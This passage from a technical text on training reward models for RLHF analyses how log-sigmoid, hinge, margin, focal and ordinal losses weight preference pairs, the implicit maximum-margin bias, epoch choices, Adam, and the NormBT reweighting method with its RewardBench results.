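Under the log-sigmoid loss, the combined weight of the ten pairs stays at 5, but their share of the total rises from 10% to 76% because the combined weight of the easy pairs falls from 45 to 1.6. Under the hinge loss, the same shift happens all at once, when the easy pairs reach the margin. Under the linear loss, the weights don't change, so the easy pairs still supply 90% of every update long after the model ranks them with near certainty.

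Whether the shift helps depends on why the ten pairs still have a gap of zero. In some, the two responses may be about equally good, so a gap near zero is correct and extra weight mostly adds noise. Others may be hard pairs, such as two proofs that differ in one subtle step, where the extra weight helps because the model still has something to learn.

The weights of mislabeled pairs change differently because their gaps often become negative. Suppose the ten pairs are like the easy ones except that someone recorded the preference backwards. Widening the easy pairs' gap to d then moves the gap of the ten to -d. Under the log-sigmoid loss, the two groups balance when d reaches log 9, or about 2.2, where ninety weights of 0.1 equal ten weights of 0.9. The wrong labels then have half the total weight, and the scores stop growing unless the network finds a way to distinguish the ten pairs from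 the ninety and memorizes them. Under the linear loss, the ninety outweigh the ten by the same amount at every step, so the gap keeps growing.

### When the model can rank every training pair correctly

Real preference datasets seldom contain the same comparison twice, so there is often no second label to contradict the first. Zhu and colleagues show how this affects the log-sigmoid loss with an example of three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two scores. But the single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the worse response. Whichever response it favours, the loss keeps falling as the gap in that direction grows, so minimizing the loss completely would make the gap infinite.

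The same thing happens to the whole dataset if the model can rank every training pair correctly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts it, training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, and the long-run behaviour of logistic regression is well understood. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the main theorem. It applies to a linear model, such as a scalar head trained on fixed features. As before, let δ_i be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, so that the gap is w·δ_i. Suppose that some w gives every training pair a positive gap. Then from any starting point, with a small enough learning rate and no regularization, gradient descent on the log-sigmoid loss follows

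w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the shortest vector for which ŵ·δ_i ≥ 1 for every pair. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so it matters less and less as log t grows. The length of w therefore grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of ŵ. Among all vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible, so it is called the maximum-margin direction.

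In ordinary classification, a constant term in the model changes which boundary the theorem gives. This doesn't happen in a reward model, because the constant b cancels from the gap between the two rewards.

The pair weights determine the direction of w. Once all the gaps are large, the log-sigmoid weight is almost exactly e^(-d). Suppose w grows without changing direction, and pair A's gap is always twice pair B's. B has about 20 times the weight of A when B's gap is 3, and about 22,000 times when B's gap is 10. In the end, only the pairs with the smallest gaps contribute to the gradient, so w becomes a weighted sum of the feature differences of these pairs, which are the support vectors of a support vector machine.

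The logarithm comes from saturation too. Consider one pair on its own, and measure time so that a constant weight of 1 would widen the gap by one point per unit. Under the log-sigmoid loss the gap grows at a rate of 1/(1 + e^d), and integrating from a gap of zero gives

t = d + e^d - 1.

A gap of 4 takes 58 units of time and a gap of 8 takes 2,988. The linear loss would need 4 and 8.

The linear loss misranks half the pairs in Long and Servedio's dataset. The dataset's three groups have feature differences of (1, 0), roughly (0.05, 1) and (0.05, -0.1). With these rounded numbers, the shortest vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1 is ŵ = (20, 0). The three gaps are then 20, 1 and 1, so the log-sigmoid loss ends up ranking every pair correctly. The second and third groups determine the direction of ŵ, and the first group, which has by far the largest gap, has no influence on it.

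Training approaches this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, while the error in direction only halves.

The theorem holds for any smooth loss that falls towards a floor, provided its weight shrinks exponentially at large gaps and does not vanish for badly misranked pairs. The loss need not be convex. The exponential loss qualifies if the learning rate is small enough at the start, so on such data it leads to the same direction as the log-sigmoid loss, even though the two treat misranked pairs very differently. The sigmoid and Savage losses do not qualify, because they can give a badly misranked pair almost no weight. The linear loss does not qualify either, because it has no floor.

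Under the hinge loss, w stops moving once every gap reaches the margin. This loss guarantees the maximum-margin boundary that Tang and colleagues attribute to it only with an added penalty on the length of w, as in a support vector machine. Without the penalty, every w for which all gaps reach the margin has zero loss, and gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches.

### Validation loss can rise while accuracy holds

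As scores grow, held-out loss can rise even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly with a score gap of 1 and misranks the other 30% with a gap of -1. Its average log-sigmoid loss is 0.61. If further training only doubles every score, the loss rises to 0.73, and if it quadruples every score, the loss rises to 1.22. Accuracy stays at 70% in both cases. The loss on the correctly ranked pairs was already low and could fall only a little, while the loss on the misranked pairs grows almost in proportion to the size of their gaps.

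Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. They observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length of the last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that developers should use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

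That advice suits a classifier better than a reward model. Scaling every score up by the same factor is harmless in best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty. A developer who trains the reward model for longer without changing the penalty may therefore get a policy that moves further from the reference model.

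### What carries over to large networks

The shift of weight carries over fully to a real reward model, because it depends only on the gaps between scores. The tendency of scores to grow carries over too. Training only a scalar head on fixed features can lengthen w, whereas full training can also lengthen the vectors h. Hong and colleagues find that the log-sigmoid loss spreads out the lengths of these vectors excessively, and they identify this as the main reason that reward models generalize poorly to unfamiliar inputs. They add a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero, which restrains extreme scores. The penalty improved accuracy on RM-Bench, a ranking benchmark, by more than 5% over the plain log-sigmoid loss. Their result suggests that score growth in a real reward model isn't always harmless, as it was in the example above.

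Convergence to the maximum-margin direction carries over to reward models much less well. Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as when the last layer's inputs have stopped changing and can be separated perfectly, or when training adjusts a single layer and the units have stopped switching on and off. Reward-model training normally changes every layer at once. It is also far too short to get close to a limit that is approached at a rate of 1/log t. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which presents a dataset of human feedback and edits, trained its reward model for at most 94 steps.

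*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that the maximum-margin direction is attractive where the theorem applies because standard bounds imply that classifiers with large margins generalize well. This is less reassuring for preference data, because the pairs with the smallest gaps determine the direction, and in a noisy dataset these are likely to include mislabeled pairs that the model has only just fit.

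### Why one or two epochs

In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still describes training reward models for a single epoch as the most common practice, and says the reason is to avoid overfitting.

In the first epoch, every pair is new, so a pair's gap reflects what the model has learned from other pairs. A small weight then means that the model could already predict the preference. From the second epoch on, a gap may be large only because the model has already trained on that pair. Saturation then shifts weight away from pairs the model has memorized, as well as those it can predict from other pairs, and toward pairs it hasn't memorized yet.

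Even within one epoch, a model can train on the same response many times. In InstructGPT's rankings of nine responses, each response appeared in eight pairs. Lambert notes that shuffling these pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead put all the comparisons for a prompt in the same batch, which gave batches of up to 2,304 comparisons from 64 prompts.

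Zhu and colleagues use their result about the first step to explain why early stopping works. After one step, the score of a response with a single comparison has hardly moved, whereas fully minimizing the loss would send it to infinity. Their account is exact only for a model with a separate score for each response, but a large network can behave almost like one when it memorizes its training data.

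The results of training for more epochs appear consistent only when loss and accuracy are considered separately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and obviously worsened its validation loss. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and the held-out loss began to rise after one to two epochs. Their remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions. *HelpSteer3* saved its reward model every 10 steps and found the lowest validation loss at step 80 of 94, before the first epoch had finished.

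Studies that looked at accuracy found less harm from additional epochs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, normally trained their reward models for one or two epochs, but held-out accuracy did not fall significantly even after five. Malik and colleagues varied the number of epochs along with the learning rate, base model and training data. In eight of their 18 combinations of base model and data, the model that scored best on RewardBench 2 had trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well in reinforcement learning had also trained for more than one epoch.

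Growing scores would produce this pattern. If accuracy holds steady while the loss rises, the model must be giving larger score gaps to the pairs it ranks wrongly or smaller gaps to the pairs it ranks correctly, and the first is much more likely under the log-sigmoid loss. The evidence is still indirect because these studies used different models and data. Measuring the gaps after each epoch would settle the matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports a result that fits less well. Its reward model with 72 billion parameters did better with a single epoch than with longer schedules. A model of that size may memorize its training pairs sooner.

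Some of the apparent consensus on training Bradley-Terry models for only one epoch comes from papers citing the same source. *HelpSteer3* and *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on yes-or-no judgments about specific qualities, both cite Zhu and colleagues as a reason for this limit. *RLBFF* trained its generative reward models, which output their judgments as text, for three epochs on its own data.

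Validation loss may also be a poor guide to how well a reward model will hold up in use. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers trained small reward models for five epochs on data without label noise. The models' validation losses differed only slightly, and the model with the highest loss held up better under optimization than some with lower losses. One epoch is a sensible default, but a developer who tries two should compare accuracy and the spread of the scores as well as the loss.

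### What Adam rescales

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train reward models with Adam or its variant AdamW, as *Nemotron-Cascade* and *RLBFF* did. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, M, and a running average of their squares, V. It then changes the parameter by

-η × M / √V,

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller and stays that way, M and √V both become ten times smaller and the step returns to its old size.

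Adam therefore counteracts one effect of saturation, the shrinking step size. In the example with 90 easy pairs, the total log-sigmoid weight falls from 50 to 6.6. Plain gradient descent would slow down accordingly, but Adam gradually restores the step size. It can't restore the easy pairs' influence, because it acts only on the batch's combined gradient, after the loss has weighted each pair. The ten remaining pairs supply 76% of the weight in that gradient with either optimizer.

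Adam's compensation takes time because, with the usual settings, V averages over roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than many reward-model runs. Suppose the gradient keeps its initial size for the first half of a 94-step run and then drops to 13% of it. At the end of the run, V still reflects the large early gradients, so Adam's step is about 18% of its early size, close to the 13% that plain gradient descent would give. For the same reason, an occasional batch of easy pairs produces a small step under Adam, as it should.

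Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, it also changes the direction of the update. Under the linear loss with fixed features, the gradient is constant, so M/√V is 1 or -1 for every parameter and they all move at the same speed. In Long and Servedio's example, Adam would move the head along (1, 1) instead of (0.29, 0.20), and the head would still misrank half the pairs. Soudry and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid loss on a small dataset. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction with or without momentum, but Adam had not reached it after two million epochs. Later work that they cite shows that the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size under adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, a relative of Adam.

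AdamW's weight decay also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which in principle stops the scores from growing indefinitely. The effect is negligible at reward-model learning rates. With *Nemotron-Cascade*'s learning rate of 0.000002 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the parameters by about 0.002%. In a run of one or two epochs, the small number of steps limits the scores far more than weight decay does.

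## Why pairs with similar internal representations get smaller updates

The tables of pair weights are based on the assumption that every pair's gap gradient is equally large. In a real network the gap gradients differ a great deal, and the choice of loss doesn't change them. Xie and colleagues (ICML 2026) trace much of the difference to representation distance, the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for the two responses. When the two vectors are close together, the pair has little effect on the parameters, even if the model ranks the responses wrongly.

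### Representation distance in the gradient

For the scalar head, the relationship is exact. The gap's gradient with respect to w is δ, the preferred response's vector minus the rejected one's. The loss multiplies this by the pair weight, which gives

length of the head's gradient = w(d) × |δ|,

where |δ| is the representation distance. Suppose the model misranks two pairs by 1 point each, so both have a log-sigmoid weight of 0.73. If their distances are 1 and 10, their gradients have lengths of 0.73 and 7.3. Even after the model learned to rank the distant pair correctly, that pair would push harder than the close one until its gap reached about 2.5.

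For the rest of the network, distance gives only an upper bound. Let J_1 and J_2 be the Jacobians of the two responses, the matrices that describe how each final-layer vector changes with the parameters below the head. The gap's gradient with respect to those parameters is the transpose of (J_1 - J_2) times w. Xie and colleagues assume that the network is smooth, in the sense that |J_1 - J_2| is at most C × |δ| for some constant C. Under this assumption,

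length of the full gradient ≤ w(d) × √(1 + C^2 × |w|^2) × |δ|.

The bound rules out a large gradient for a very close pair, but it allows a distant pair to have a small one. The assumption can also fail, since two different texts might have nearly the same final vector even though those vectors depend on the parameters in different ways.

Distant pairs also saturate sooner, which partly offsets the imbalance. If only the head trains, a gradient step on one pair widens its gap by an amount proportional to w(d) × |δ|^2. Suppose two pairs have distances of 3 and 1, both start from a gap of zero, and training on one doesn't affect the other. At first their log-sigmoid gradients have lengths of 1.5 and 0.5. By the time the close pair's gap reaches 2.2, the distant pair's gap is about 4.5, and the gradient lengths have fallen to 0.03 for the distant pair and 0.10 for the close one. Under the linear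 loss, the distant pair's gradient stays three times as long as the close pair's throughout training.

### Measured gradients and distances

To separate the effects of weight and representation distance, Xie and colleagues grouped preference pairs by score gap, so that the pairs in each group had nearly the same weight. Within every group, the gradient grew with representation distance. They also measured how distance correlated with the length of the score gap's full gradient, including the part below the head. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later. Distance therefore predicts the length of the full gradient well in these two models, although the theory gives only a bound.

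Among RewardBench's four categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs differ by a single error. In one such pair, the prompt asks for a Go function that finds the largest prime factor of n. The correct answer checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, while the rejected one checks n, and the rest of the code is identical. In contrast, a typical safety pair consists of a refusal and an answer to a harmful request, which have almost nothing in common.

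Under the log-sigmoid loss, a difficult pair can have a large weight and still get a small update, if the pair is difficult because the model represents its two responses similarly. This complicates the usual account, in which training concentrates on difficult pairs because the loss gives them more weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this weighting "a form of implicit hard-example mining". The category measurements come from benchmark pairs, not training pairs, so they don't show how much reasoning data influenced any particular run. However, distances varied widely throughout training in both of the training sets that Xie and colleagues used.

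### How NormBT rescales each pair

To offset the smaller updates, NormBT multiplies each pair's log-sigmoid loss by a factor that is larger for pairs with similar representations. Ideally, the factor would be one divided by the length of the full gradient of the reward gap, so that only the pair weight would determine the size of the update. Computing that length for every pair requires extra backward passes through the network, so NormBT substitutes the distance between the two responses' representations, which the model has already computed to score them.

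The typical distance drifts as the network trains, so a factor of one divided by the distance would drift too, and with it the overall scale of the loss. NormBT therefore also multiplies by a running average of the distance, μ, which keeps the factor close to 1 on average:

loss = c × log(1 + e^(-d)), with c = μ / (|δ| + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The gradient calculation treats c as a constant because otherwise the model could lower the loss just by moving the two vectors apart.

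If the average distance is 10, NormBT gives a pair at a distance of 2 a factor of 5 and a pair at a distance of 20 a factor of 0.5. Both then contribute a head gradient of length 10 × w(d), so the lengths differ only if the score gaps do. The direction of each gradient stays the same. A step along a short δ still widens the score gap less than an equally long step along a long δ, so NormBT removes the effect of distance on the length of the head gradient but not on how quickly the model learns to separate a pair.

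### Results on RewardBench

Xie and colleagues trained both base models on two sets of 80,000 pairs. One was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets, and the other was the curated Skywork collection, with pairs that overlap RewardBench removed. Each run trained all the parameters for one epoch, or roughly 313 steps. They searched over learning rates for the plain log-sigmoid loss and reported its best result, which makes the comparison fairer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

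| Training data and base model | Average, log-sigmoid | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, log-sigmoid | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b-it | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Skywork, gemma-2b-it | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

The 75.24 average seems to be a mistake. The four category scores average 74.70, which would make the gain in that row 2.3 points instead of 1.7.

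Most of the improvement was in reasoning, as the theory predicts. With gemma on Unified-Feedback, the changes in the other three categories cancelled out almost exactly. With Llama on the Skywork data, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% and safety from 89.9% to 88.8%. Xie and colleagues also looked at the benchmark pairs that only one of the two losses ranked correctly, and NormBT's advantage was clearest among pairs with small representation distances. This is better evidence for their explanation than the averages, because a general improvement in training would not favour close pairs.

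In a repeat of the comparison with five random seeds per loss on 40,000 pairs, average accuracy rose by 1.46 points (standard error 0.61) and reasoning accuracy rose by 5.16 points (standard error 2.13). The gain in reasoning is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. These errors also imply that the difference in average accuracy between two single runs varies by about 1.4 points by chance.

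The other losses had only one reported run each, so small differences in their scores may be noise. With gemma on Unified-Feedback, the plain loss scored 72.25%. A version that subtracts a margin based on the annotators' ratings scored 71.23%, a difference well within the noise. Label smoothing, which treats each recorded preference as slightly uncertain, scored 69.95%, and multiplying the loss by the rating difference scored 72.53%. Adding NormBT raised all three scores, most of all for label smoothing, which reached 73.46%.

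*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ranked the losses differently with the same base model and benchmark. In one of its training setups, the plain loss averaged 61.1%, the margin 62.1% and label smoothing 65.8%. The plain loss scored 11 points lower there than in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so differences in data and training can outweigh the choice between these losses.

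Some common training techniques don't appear to solve this problem. Layer normalization, which standardizes each vector before it reaches the head, left the average at 72.25%. It fixes the scale of individual vectors, but two nearly identical responses still have nearly identical vectors afterwards. Gradient clipping, which scored 72.69%, limits the combined gradient of a batch and can't change the balance between the pairs in it. The regularizer of Hong and colleagues, which restrains extreme scores, gave 72.23%.

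### Other benchmarks and best-of-N selection

NormBT's gains on harder benchmarks vary. In a comparison of one plain model with its NormBT counterpart, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2, from 57.9% to 59.0% on RM-Bench, and from 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations, which aims to predict how well a reward model will work in RLHF. Accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions stayed at about 50%, which is disappointing because subtle errors in code are the main case for using NormBT. A larger update may not help when a small model has no useful representation of the error.

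The best-of-N test used the gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback and 1,000 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a reward model selected the best of up to 402 responses, and a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the selected response. Responses selected with NormBT scored higher than those selected with any baseline. The larger model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it may share weaknesses with the models it was used to evaluate. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which they name as a further test.

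### How much depends on the running average

NormBT's formula is simple, but its performance depends on the details. Without the running average, the RewardBench average fell to 67.78% and reasoning to 65.04%, far below the plain loss. Replacing the last-token distance with cosine similarity gave an average of 71.88%, and averaging the vectors over all tokens before taking the distance gave 69.68%. The lower score from averaging over tokens is consistent with the derivation, because the head takes only the last token's vector as input. The running average's exact decay rate matters less. Keeping 80% or 85% of the old value at each step, instead of 90%, gave 73.20% and 73.62%.

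Xie and colleagues attribute the drop without a running average to the drifting scale of the vectors, but the model may instead have trained too slowly if the learning rate stayed the same in this test. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, under which dividing every loss by a distance of 10 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 10. Adam, which most developers use, would gradually compensate for such a change, so the running average might matter less with it. Adam would not remove the imbalance between close and distant pairs.

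### Whether the effect is a bias

Calling the influence of distance a bias assumes that two pairs with the same prediction error should have equally large updates. Statistical theory gives a reason to disagree. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, study which pairs a developer should pay annotators to label. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a scalar head on fixed features, one pair contributes

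p(1 - p) × δδ^T,

where p is the predicted probability of either choice. Doubling the representation distance therefore quadruples the information, provided that p stays the same. If the two vectors nearly coincide, almost any head gives the responses similar scores, and the annotator's choice reveals little about which head is right.

The most informative pairs are therefore far apart in representation but close in predicted score. Shen and colleagues selected pairs to maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, and compared this with other selection methods on responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger reward models labeled the pairs in place of annotators. Their method and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best rankings and the best choices among 500 responses.

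This doesn't refute NormBT, because choosing which pairs to label is different from weighting pairs already labeled. But if the features are fixed and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, maximum likelihood already gives the most precise estimate for a large dataset, and reweighting the pairs makes it less precise. The case for NormBT therefore depends on the features changing during training. A network that gives correct and faulty code almost the same vector needs to learn to separate them, and larger updates from such pairs may help it do so.

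When the features are fixed, reweighting can make a reward model misrank pairs it had ranked correctly, as Long and Servedio's dataset shows. Its three groups of feature differences have lengths of about 1, 1 and 0.11, and a head trained with the linear loss misranks the last group, which is half the data. Dividing each difference by its length changes the average direction from (0.29, 0.20) to about (0.49, -0.20). The head then ranks the last group correctly but misranks the second, which is a quarter of the data. Training with the log-sigmoid loss would eventually rank all three groups correctly, with or without the division. At large score gaps, multiplying a pair's loss by 5 has the same effect as lowering its gap by 1.6, which matters less as the scores grow. When fixed features can separate the data, NormBT therefore changes the early steps but not the final direction, though a single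 epoch may consist only of early steps.

### Close pairs with unreliable labels

Two responses may also have similar representations because neither is much better than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels may become noisy when the responses are too similar. NormBT would amplify this noise, because it scales up a near-duplicate pair at a hundredth of the average distance by a factor of almost 100, limited only by ε. A mislabeled pair then changes the head as much as any other pair with the same reward gap, in a direction that depends on incidental differences in wording.

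The danger depends on whether the distance between two responses' representations reflects their difference in quality. In the Go example it doesn't, because one wrong letter makes the function useless, and a test can confirm the label. For two paraphrases of the same advice, the distance and the difference in quality are both small, so an annotator may be guessing. Xie and colleagues argue that most close pairs in their data are like the Go example, because the datasets were curated and they removed pairs with identical ratings. They accept that noisier datasets, or ones with many near-duplicates, may need more care. Training on data with some labels deliberately reversed would show how much more care is needed.

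No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The experiments cover only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. A larger model may separate subtle pairs well enough to need less help.

The closest later work learns from data how much weight to give each pair. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), which shares a contributor with NormBT, keeps the log-sigmoid loss but gives each pair an adjustable multiplier. The method repeatedly trains a model, calculates how a small change in each multiplier would affect the loss on a small trusted dataset, and adjusts the multipliers accordingly. With about 155,000 comparisons from the public chatbot arena, this reduced the held-out loss on science, mathematics and coding pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.693. When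 the team added pairs that the arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the multipliers on those pairs shifted downward. Multipliers learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Driss and colleagues did not test NormBT, but one of their results is relevant to it. A rule that computes each multiplier from a weighted sum of text-embedding coordinates did about as well as a separate multiplier for every pair. Such a sum can't calculate the distance between two responses, so most of the benefit must have come from other properties, such as the topic of the prompt. The rule could still favour topics in which the responses tend to be close, including code. Plotting the learned multipliers against representation distance would show whether close pairs deserve extra weight because they are close.

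## Margins, focal weighting and temperature

NormBT scales each pair's log-sigmoid loss without changing the shape of the curve. Margins, focal weighting and temperature instead change where the loss saturates, or how sharply. In a comparison of eight losses on a large reward model, such changes brought almost no benefit, but several recent papers report sizeable gains from margins that vary from pair to pair.

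### How each change alters the pair weight

The table gives the pair weights at the five score gaps used earlier, where p is sigmoid(d), the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice.

| Loss | Pair weight | Gap -4 | Gap -0.5 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 1 - p | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Margin inside, m = 3 | sigmoid(m - d) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
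| Margin outside, m = 3 | m × (1 - p) | 2.95 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | sigmoid(-d/T) / T | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | (1 - p)^γ × (1 - p - γ × p × log p) | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| Focal with penalty, γ = 2 | 1 - p if misranked, otherwise 2^γ × focal weight | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| Tempered log, t = -1 | p^(1 - t) × (1 - p) | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

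A margin inside the log-sigmoid replaces d with d - m, which shifts the whole curve to the right. With a margin of 3, a pair with a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.12, because its gap is still one point short of the margin. The weight of a badly misranked pair hardly changes, since it was already close to 1. At large gaps the weight is roughly e^m × e^(-d), so a margin of 3 multiplies the weight of a well-ranked pair by about 20.

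A margin outside the log-sigmoid multiplies the loss, so it raises the weight by the same factor at every gap, including on the model's worst mistakes. For well-ranked pairs, multiplying the loss by m has about the same effect as an inside margin of log m, so a multiplier of 3 acts like an inside margin of only 1.1.

Temperature divides the reward gap by a constant T before the log-sigmoid is applied. A value above 1 stretches the curve, so pairs saturate at larger gaps. But a reward model with head w and temperature T has the same loss as one with head w/T and no temperature, and the gradients for the layers below the head are also the same. Temperature therefore changes only the head's effective initial size and how fast it learns. There is little reason to expect it to improve ranking accuracy much once the learning rate is reasonable.

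Focal loss comes from image classification, where it keeps the many easy examples from outweighing the hard ones. It multiplies the log-sigmoid loss by (1 - p)^γ. At large gaps d, a comparison's weight falls in proportion to e^(-(γ + 1)d), so with γ = 2 each extra point of gap divides the weight by about 20, compared with 2.7 for the plain log-sigmoid loss.

A variant from the InternLM2 reward models instead uses the factor (1 - 2 × max(p - 0.5, 0))^γ. Liu and colleagues, who tested both, describe it as a penalty on predictions close to a tie. For misranked pairs the factor is 1, so the loss is the plain log-sigmoid loss. For correctly ranked pairs it is (2(1 - p))^γ, so the loss is 2^γ times the focal loss. With γ = 2, the weight therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1.19 as the gap passes zero, and pairs the model has only just ranked correctly count for more than its worst mistakes.

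The tempered log replaces log p with (p^(1 - t) - 1)/(1 - t), which approaches the ordinary logarithm as t approaches 1 and gives the sigmoid loss at t = 0. Liu and colleagues used negative values of t, which move the loss further from the logarithm. The weight then peaks at a gap of log(1 - t), or 0.69 when t is -1, so the loss concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a small gap. A pair with a gap of -4 gets almost no weight.

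### Margins from annotators' ratings

All of these losses treat two pairs with the same gap alike. If annotators also record how much better the preferred response is, the margin can differ from pair to pair. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and Meta tried one set of inside margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these ratings. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the margins improved the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness model, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart.

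Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) moved the rating outside the log-sigmoid, multiplying the loss by 3, 2 or 1, and got better results than with Llama 2's design, which puts a margin inside. The two designs weight well-ranked pairs very differently, even with similar numbers. By the exchange rate above, margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 inside the log-sigmoid multiply the weights of these pairs by about 20, 7, 2.7 and 1.

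In 2024, Apple instead turned each rating into a probability, for instance 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. If q is that probability and p is the reward model's predicted probability, the pair's weight is q - p. A pair with q = 0.75 has zero weight at a gap of about 1.1, and the loss shrinks any larger gap. A margin only sets a minimum gap, so it never causes the loss to push the scores back together.

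*Beyond Binary Preferences* calls all three designs ad hoc. None of them comes from a model of how people choose a rating, and somebody has to set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever the rating scale changes. The criticism seems fair, since nobody has a principled reason to think that "significantly better" is worth exactly 3 points on a scale whose unit is arbitrary.

### Learning the thresholds

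The alternative proposed in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The training data, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, rate each pair on a seven-level scale from -3 to 3. Six thresholds cut the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals, one per rating, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. If the interval for a rating runs from a to b, the model assumes that

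P(rating) = sigmoid(b - d) - sigmoid(a - d).

Taking the negative logarithm and differentiating gives a surprisingly simple pair weight:

w(d) = sigmoid(a - d) + sigmoid(b - d) - 1.

The interval for the strongest rating has no upper end, so its second term is 1 and the weight reduces to sigmoid(a - d). This is the weight from the log-sigmoid loss with an inside margin, except that the margin is a learned threshold. For a rating in the middle of the scale, the weight is zero when the gap is at the centre of the interval and negative when the gap is larger, much as with Apple's soft labels. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 2, a pair with that rating and a gap of 4 has a weight of -0.83. The ordinal model therefore combines a minimum gap for the strongest preferences with a target gap for the others. A penalty on the size of the thresholds stops them, and the scores with them, from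 growing indefinitely.

The experiments compared the losses on three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, using a single random seed. The ordinal model with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons. Its best result came from Llama on HelpSteer2, with a RewardBench average of 84.3%, against 80.2% for inside margins, 75.7% for outside margins and 72.2% for soft labels. With Zephyr on the same data, the order was almost reversed, with soft labels at 80.7%, outside margins at 78.1%, and the ordinal model and inside margins both at 76.8%. Outside margins beat inside margins in only seven of the twelve comparisons, which gives little support to Nvidia's finding that outside margins work better.

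The main results leave out the plain log-sigmoid loss, which would be the most useful comparison. It does appear in an analysis of the Llama models' errors on RewardBench, where the plain model misranked 433 pairs by an average of 3.8 points and the ordinal model misranked 282 by an average of 0.5. The ordinal model's lower error count is encouraging, but it is lower than the model's accuracies in the main results imply, so it may come from another run. The smaller size of its errors is harder to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds holds its scores down and nothing comparable restrains the plain model's. A half-point error on the ordinal model's compressed scale may therefore reflect as much confidence as a larger error on the plain model's scale.

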